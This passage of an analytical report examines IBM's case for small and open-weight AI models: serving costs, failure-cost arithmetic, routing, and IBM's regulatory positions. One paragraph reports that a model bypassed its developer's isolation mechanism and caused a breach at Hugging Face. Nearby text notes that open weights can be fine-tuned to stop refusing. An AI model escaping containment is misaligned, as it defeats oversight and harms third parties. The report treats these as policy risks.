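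Both designs may also be too slow for practical use. Ivezic (2026), in *AI Chip Design*, describes the 52-fold improvement as a cut in estimated latency, which is predicted rather than measured on a working chip, and judges the designs by how close they come to real time. That is the right standard for a decoder, because one that can't keep up with its quantum computer accumulates a backlog of errors. If real-time operation required a 100-fold speedup, the $26 would have bought nothing usable. If it required 500-fold, neither design would be ready, and the difference between them would matter much less.

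### Running GLM-5.2 on 544 chips

IBM's strongest evidence on running costs comes from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model is a mixture of experts with about 753 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. Hess (2026), in *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have*, reports that IBM Research and Red Hat ran it on 544 NVIDIA H100 chips using llm-d, an open-source project that IBM helped found. This software spreads a model across many machines and routes each request to one of them.

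The system served up to 3,000 coding agents at once, although 2,500 was the comfortable level, and produced more than 6.6 million tokens a minute at its peak. Hess says that at cloud rental rates it cost 5 to 10 times less per token than equivalent commercial services.

Most of the saving comes from not processing the same text twice. *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d*, a study by Ayoub, Fama and colleagues at Red Hat and IBM, analysed 219 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request from a session's main agent contained 195,000 tokens and produced 317 tokens of output. Ninety-six percent of main-agent requests repeated at least 90% of an earlier request word for word, because an agent sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step.

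After processing text, a model can keep the record of earlier tokens that its attention layers need. For GLM-5.2, this record takes about 45 kilobytes per token, or nearly 9 GB for the median request. The llm-d software sends each new request to a machine that already has the right record, and moves records into ordinary memory when the chips' memory fills up. In one test, Ayoub and colleagues restricted the chips' memory and simulated 128 users. The median wait for a first token was 8.3 seconds when the system could restore old records from ordinary memory and 59 seconds when it had to recompute them.

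They also published enough detail to work out the costs for a smaller system of 64 newer H200 chips. At $2.71 per chip per hour and full load, a million tokens cost about $0.10, close to the $0.11 that IBM reports for its chip-design work. Input made up 98.6% of the tokens. The table compares this cost with the list prices that Ayoub and colleagues give, for the same mix of input and output. The last column assumes that 95% of the input qualifies for the supplier's caching discount.

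| Cost per million tokens | Without caching discount | With caching discount |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, self-hosted at full load | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2, bought from Z.ai | $1.44 | $0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, bought from Anthropic | $5.28 | $1.06 |

The caching discount cuts the cost advantage of self-hosting GLM-5.2 from about 15-fold to just under 4-fold. The advantage over Opus falls from 54-fold to about 11-fold, and part of that advantage comes from using a different model, which may fail more often.

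The $0.10 figure also assumes that the chips are busy day and night. Ayoub and colleagues point out that the cost per token rises in inverse proportion as use falls, and that their figures cover only chip rental, not storage, engineering or support. Renting the 64 chips costs about $1.5 million a year, however much they are used. Below about a quarter of full load, buying GLM-5.2 from Z.ai would be cheaper. If the company also needs five engineers at, say, $250,000 each, the break-even point rises to almost half of full load. Few companies have enough work to keep such a system half busy through nights and weekends.

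The workload also has to be repetitive. Coding agents meet this condition, and they are a large and growing part of business use. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models, cites an OpenAI figure that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June 2026. But a company that asks a model to sort thousands of unrelated short emails would save less, because it has much less text to reuse.

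None of this supports small models, because GLM-5.2 has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest Granite 4.2 model. If anything, the result weakens the case for small models. GLM-5.2 uses only 39 billion parameters per token, while the largest Granite uses all 30 billion of its parameters, so GLM-5.2 does only about 30% more arithmetic per token. It needs far more memory, but on a busy system thousands of users share that memory.

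A small model has its biggest cost advantage when a company must use its own machines and doesn't have much work for them. The 8-billion-parameter Granite fits on one H200, which would cost about $24,000 a year at the same rental rate, and it would also run on a cheaper chip. GLM-5.2 needs at least eight H200s, which would cost about $190,000 a year. But if the company can send its data elsewhere, $24,000 would buy more than 60 billion tokens of GLM-5.2 from Z.ai at the discounted rate above. So for many low-volume users, privacy or speed is a better reason than cost to run a small model in-house.

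### Adding the cost of failures

All these comparisons stop at the price of tokens. A business also pays for the jobs that go wrong:

$$\text{expected cost per job} = \text{model cost} + \text{failure rate} \times \text{cost of repair}$$

The model cost here is an average over many runs. Krishna notes that an agent can reach the same answer by different routes, so one run might cost $0.02 and another $2. The cost of repair includes noticing the mistake, redoing the work and making up for any harm it caused in the meantime.

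Take an invented example. A cheap model costs $0.10 per job and succeeds 80% of the time, and an expensive one costs $1.00 and succeeds 95% of the time. The expensive model costs $0.90 more and prevents 15 failures in every 100 jobs, so the two break even when a repair costs

$$\frac{1.00 - 0.10}{0.20 - 0.05} = 6 \text{ dollars}.$$

| Cost of one repair | Cheap model, total per job | Expensive model, total per job |
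|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.30 | $1.05 |
| $6 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| $50 | $10.10 | $3.50 |

At $40 an hour, nine minutes of an employee's time costs $6. If a failed job takes longer than that to find and fix, the higher-priced model costs less overall. A wrong payment to a supplier takes much longer, but a bad draft of a product description probably takes less time because the person who asked for it can see at once that it is bad and try again.

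The difference in failure rates matters as much as the cost of repairing a mistake. If both models get 99% of invoices right, the cheaper one costs less per finished invoice no matter how expensive a mistake is, because the other model doesn't prevent any more mistakes. This is the best version of IBM's argument for fit-for-purpose models, and it applies to large open models as well as small ones. Fine-tuning can pay for itself by closing the gap in failure rates on one task, even if the model remains much worse at everything else.

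A low token price saves little on a short job. If the models in the example cost a hundredth as much, $0.001 and $0.01 per job, and had the same failure rates, the small model would be cheaper overall only if repairing a failure cost less than six cents. Almost any human attention costs more than that. A small model is a good choice for sorting emails if it sorts them about as well as a large one, but the fraction of a cent it saves on each email can't make up for many mistakes.

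The same formula applies to Krishna's claim. Suppose "90% as good" means finishing 90% as many jobs, so that the open model succeeds 85.5% of the time when the frontier model succeeds 95% of the time. If the frontier model costs $1.00 per job and the open one costs $0.10 to $0.25, the open model is cheaper overall as long as repairing a failed job costs less than roughly $8 to $9.50. That would make it the better buy for a lot of work, but not for work where a mistake takes someone half an hour to fix.

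### Discounts, cheaper tiers and routing

Frontier suppliers can counter IBM's price argument by cutting their own prices. They already offer caching discounts and sell cheaper models alongside their flagships. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90% of flagship capability for one-sixth of the cost. That is about 17%, in the middle of the range Krishna gives for open-weight models. A customer may therefore get much the same savings without running a model itself. According to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, speakers at a September conference credited cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as open models, with helping businesses control costs.

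Suppliers can also withdraw these bargains. In Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, Krishna predicted that token prices would go "way up" because suppliers had to justify their capital investments. He may be right, but a company that rents its chips is exposed to price rises too, and one that buys them risks having them go out of date before it recovers their cost.

Open models may also save money for companies that ignore IBM's advice and use only frontier models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that the existence of open-weight models limits what frontier labs can charge, even if those models don't win market share.

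Routing sends each job to the cheapest model that can do it, so a company doesn't have to choose one model for everything. Patience reports that Google's new Gemini agent picks between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost, and that Microsoft has released a small model just for routing requests. IBM also sells routing tools.

A router can predict which jobs are hard, or it can try the cheap model first and send the failures to the expensive one. With the invented figures above, the second method costs $0.10 for every job plus $1.00 for the 20% that fail, or $0.30 on average. That is $0.70 less than using the expensive model every time. If the expensive model still completes every job it could have done alone, no more jobs fail than if it had handled them all.

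But this works only if the failures are caught. If checking each answer costs more than $0.70, the saving is gone. An automatic test of code may cost almost nothing, but checking a contract summary may require a lawyer to read the contract, which would cost far more than the tokens.

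## How the position shapes IBM's views on risk and regulation

How serious a mistake is depends on what a company uses a model for, and IBM similarly advises governments to judge risk by use. In January 2020 its policy staff proposed "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself.

IBM's case for regulation, like its business case, is based on many models doing many different jobs. One bank might use a model to summarise reports, while another uses the same model to help decide who gets a mortgage. Since the model is the same, the difference in risk must come from the job. IBM concludes that governments should write strict rules for risky jobs and light ones for the rest. It also wants governments to hold the companies that build and use AI responsible for the results, and it opposes requiring a licence to build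 a model.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes differ, and they mainly govern the products rather than the wrench. Montgomery asked Congress to make companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. Developers would also have to disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. This disclosure duty applies whatever the use, so IBM has never quite argued that governments should leave the technology itself unregulated.

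IBM (2023), a reissue of the 2020 proposal, divides responsibility between "providers", who supply models and tools, and "owners", who use them. Both would first assess how much harm a system could do, based on its intended use, how much people rely on it and how involved a human is. High-risk uses would then need a detailed assessment that an auditor could check. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) applies similar reasoning to testing, arguing that a general score for fairness or toxicity means less once a model is used for a particular task.

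Krishna said in autumn 2023 that he wanted AI's creators held accountable, and that this probably didn't make him "very popular amongst everybody". He acknowledged that IBM would face legal risk too, but said the risk was limited, partly because IBM mostly builds models for other companies. The 2020 proposal was gentler, suggesting that governments give some liability protection to companies that certify to recognised standards.

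IBM opposed licences, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing the most powerful models at the same hearing where Montgomery testified. In Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, IBM warned that licences would raise costs, disadvantage small and open-source developers, and risk "regulatory capture", where the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research organisations that promotes open AI development. Both companies favoured openness, although Meta's open models were far larger than IBM's.

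### Which beliefs depend on small models

IBM's call for precision regulation came about three years before its case for small language models, so IBM can't have derived the policy from that case. The two fit together, though, because precision regulation focuses on how AI is used. A model that can only write Ansible scripts has few uses, so a regulator who examines them will cover nearly everything that could go wrong.

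Use-based rules are harder to apply to general models, because neither the developer nor the regulator can list everything that people will do with such a model. Cox (2025), in *Testimony of David Cox*, recommended use-based rules even though he told a Senate subcommittee that language models were like "an AI Swiss Army knife". He also said that banks needed "domain-specialized tools that are right-sized for the task", and used this point to argue for smaller models.

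Krishna's favourite comparison has a similar problem. He told Masters of Scale that businesses were using an 18-wheeler for everything, including taking the kids to school. This is a good argument about cost, but governments require a special licence to drive an 18-wheeler, whatever it is carrying, because a heavy vehicle can do more damage than a car. If frontier models are like 18-wheelers, the comparison supports special rules for them.

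Krishna also doubts that frontier developers' current approach will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass human intelligence. In *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, Morgan (2025) reports that Krishna put the odds at 0% to 1% with current technologies. Krishna thought AGI would need something beyond large language models, although he expected current AI to unlock trillions of dollars of productivity.

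In the same podcast interview, Krishna argued that the developers' spending could not pay off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon*, gives the calculation. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion, so 100 gigawatts would cost $8 trillion, and companies would need roughly $800 billion of profit just to pay the interest.

That figure implies an interest rate of 10% a year. At 5%, the interest would be $400 billion a year. Morgan had also heard estimates of $50 billion per gigawatt, which would reduce the total to $5 trillion. But interest may not be the largest cost. Krishna said the owners would have to replace the equipment after five years. If even half of the $8 trillion went on equipment, replacing it would cost $800 billion a year on top of the interest. In 2026 he told Masters of Scale that the promised data centres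 would need about $4 trillion of extra revenue, and asked where it would come from.

Neither belief follows from the case for small models. A company can think a 3-billion-parameter model is right for its invoices and still expect AGI by 2028. The doubts about spending are more closely related to that case, since frontier developers will earn less if most work moves to cheaper models. But a crash would also hurt IBM's plan, because developers use large models to train small ones and the best open-weight models are expensive to train.

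The AGI estimate matters more for policy, because someone who puts the odds of AGI at 1% has little reason to want special rules for the companies trying to build it. Even in 2025, 1% was a very confident estimate, and METR's finding that some abilities were still growing exponentially in November 2026 makes it harder to defend. A model could also be dangerous well before it was generally intelligent.

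### Rules triggered by training compute

The main alternative to use-based regulation sets extra duties for models above a certain scale. Regulators usually measure scale by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, and it roughly predicts how capable the model will be.

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses of AI and the most capable models. It has strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, much as IBM proposed. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below that threshold if it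 judges the model capable enough.

A common estimate of training compute is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

The factor of 6 is the two operations per parameter for each token that it takes to run the model, plus about four more to adjust the parameters. Granite 4.1 was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, is a convenient comparison because it was trained on about 15.6 trillion.

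| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 7.2% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 380% |

A 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The extra training that turned Granite 4.1 into a reasoning model could raise its total training compute, but would have to nearly quadruple it to reach the threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, about 37 times the estimated training compute of the largest Granite model.

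Scale-based rules would place almost no burden on IBM's own models and would fall instead on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Use-based rules fall mostly on the banks, hospitals and employers that use the models, which are IBM's customers. IBM asks for rules "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems" in *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*. It also sells software for complying with such rules, and Krishna advertises an operating layer that "keeps the record a regulator will one day ask for".

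Scale-based rules could hurt IBM now that it recommends open-weight models of any size. A ban on releasing the weights of models above the EU threshold would not affect Granite, but it could make unavailable some of the large models that IBM wants its customers to run. Others might stay below the threshold. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that IBM ran on 544 chips, uses only 39 billion of its parameters per token, so its developer could train it on nearly 43 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

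The case for small models provides one good argument against regulating models by compute alone. A small model that learns from a large one's outputs can gain abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from scratch. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. This is a reason to test what models can do, but not to look only at how businesses use them.

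### What IBM has supported and opposed

IBM welcomed European regulation at first. IBM (2021) commended the European Commission for following key recommendations of its expert group on AI ethics when it drafted the AI Act. That draft dealt almost entirely with uses of AI, and European lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

IBM then signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with those later rules. Kroet (2025) lists it among the first 26 signatories in August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the European Commission describes the safety chapter as covering risks from "the most advanced models". By the estimate above, no Granite 4.1 model comes under it automatically, so the signature mainly committed IBM to documenting its models and respecting copyright. (Krishna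 has since told Masters of Scale that IBM is "not a foundation model provider", which is an odd description of a company that signed a code written for them.)

In the United States, IBM's requests have become more modest. In 2023 Montgomery wanted Congress to create new duties to disclose and assess AI systems. According to FedScoop, IBM opposed a new federal agency for AI but supported the work of existing ones. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna said he wanted federal legislation and was sorry that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed. But when asked what the federal government should require, he pointed to existing laws, such as those against mail fraud and consumer abuse.

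Krishna has accepted one kind of check on models themselves. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, a 2026 interview about government reviews of AI models for national security risks, he said the reviews would serve everybody well if they took "a few days or a few weeks", but he feared they would become a "bloated bureaucracy". These reviews are an important exception to precision regulation, because they assess what a model can do before anyone knows how businesses will use it.

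Krishna's view of Europe had become much harsher by November 2026. In IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), he praised India for regulating lightly and said that over-regulation had left Europe with "no ecosystem at all". That is an exaggeration, since the Commission's list of signatories to the code includes three European developers, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Europe may well have fewer AI companies than it would have had with lighter rules, but Krishna didn't say which rules he blamed. The omission matters because IBM had asked for some of Europe's rules.

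IBM did not sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company. They agreed that frontier developers should track dangerous abilities in areas such as biology, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, hire outside auditors and set up independent board committees. IBM signed a White House pledge in 2023, so it has no general objection to voluntary commitments. It is unclear whether the White House invited IBM to sign the 2026 accord.

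The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "exponential" growth of AI a warning sign (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026) and urged the industry to slow down. In November he proposed laws that would require frontier developers to accept outside testing and let the government block risky training. IBM appears to have made no public statement about the accord or Amodei's proposals. Its earlier positions suggest that it would dislike letting the government block training, but Krishna's remarks about security reviews suggest that it might accept quick outside tests.

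### Dangers that come before any business use

Precision regulation depends on someone putting a model to a use and on a regulator being able to find out who did, and neither is guaranteed. According to Deutscher, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web. That model did harm without a bank or hospital having to deploy it. Montgomery had told senators in 2023 that a six-month pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today", but by 2026 at least one developer had lost control of a system.

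Criminals and hostile governments are also a problem, because they won't comply with requirements such as impact assessments. The fraud laws Krishna mentioned can punish offenders afterwards, but only if the police can identify and reach them. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in a hospital's network, or help someone make a biological weapon, most of the danger comes from the model's ability.

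Open weights make misuse harder to manage. The developer of a proprietary model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, add new safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can copy them and fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best proprietary ones in cybersecurity, compared with four months for AI abilities in general. If a proprietary model could break into well-defended networks in January, a downloadable model might do the same by July or August, with no supplier monitoring who used it. Safeguards on proprietary models would give defenders about half a year to fix their systems, and many hospitals and local governments take longer than that.

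This objection is weak against the Granite models, which do poorly on difficult tasks, but much stronger against the largest open-weight models. IBM's policy position therefore became harder to defend when the company shifted its emphasis from small models to open ones, even though the policy hardly changed. Use-based regulation suited thousands of narrow models reasonably well, but a downloadable model close to the frontier also needs some other safeguard.

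IBM replies that openness also makes AI safer. Cox told senators that open models let regulators, academics and businesses inspect and improve the technology, and compared them to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Outside researchers can do experiments on open weights that they couldn't do through a company's website. But the comparison with Linux is weaker than it looks. Linux users install repairs because they want the flaws fixed, while a criminal who has downloaded a model that is good at hacking wouldn't want that ability removed.

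The argument about power is better. Cox said that the future of AI "should be controlled by the many, not the few", and licences that only a handful of companies could afford would give those companies great influence over everyone else. Open models hold down prices and give customers an alternative if a supplier changes its terms. They also let defenders run a capable model on sensitive systems without sending their data to anyone.

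EconoTimes reports that Krishna estimates China leads in open-weight models by about six months. If that is right, an American ban on releasing powerful weights would mostly block downloads of American models, and people could still download powerful Chinese ones. Controls on the most dangerous open models would need Chinese cooperation to work, but a government could still require tests before release and use the results to warn hospitals and power companies about the threats to expect.

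### Granite's certificate and transparency score

IBM often cites two outside assessments as evidence that Granite is trustworthy. One is certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it, how staff assess risks and how they monitor systems after release. In 2025, according to IBM, Granite became the first family of open language models to receive this certification. An auditor checks that the organisation has these procedures and follows them. The certificate doesn't show that a model is accurate, fair or incapable of causing serious harm. It could still be valuable to IBM, particularly if governments adopted the company's 2020 suggestion to limit liability for companies that certify.

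Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models, such as the training data, computing power and rules for use. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, the highest of any company, while the average was about 40. This disclosure helps a bank that has to explain to its regulator where a model came from. But the index does not measure safety, so a developer could score well by fully documenting a dangerous model. Despite its high score, IBM also did not name the teacher and judge models for Granite 4.1.

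By IBM's reasoning, a certificate cannot establish that a model is low-risk, because the risk depends on how the model is used. A bank that uses Granite in lending still has to test whether its own system treats applicants fairly. For dangers such as hacking, Granite's test scores are more informative than its certificate. The largest Granite 4.2 model failed most of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, which makes it poorly suited to sophisticated attacks.
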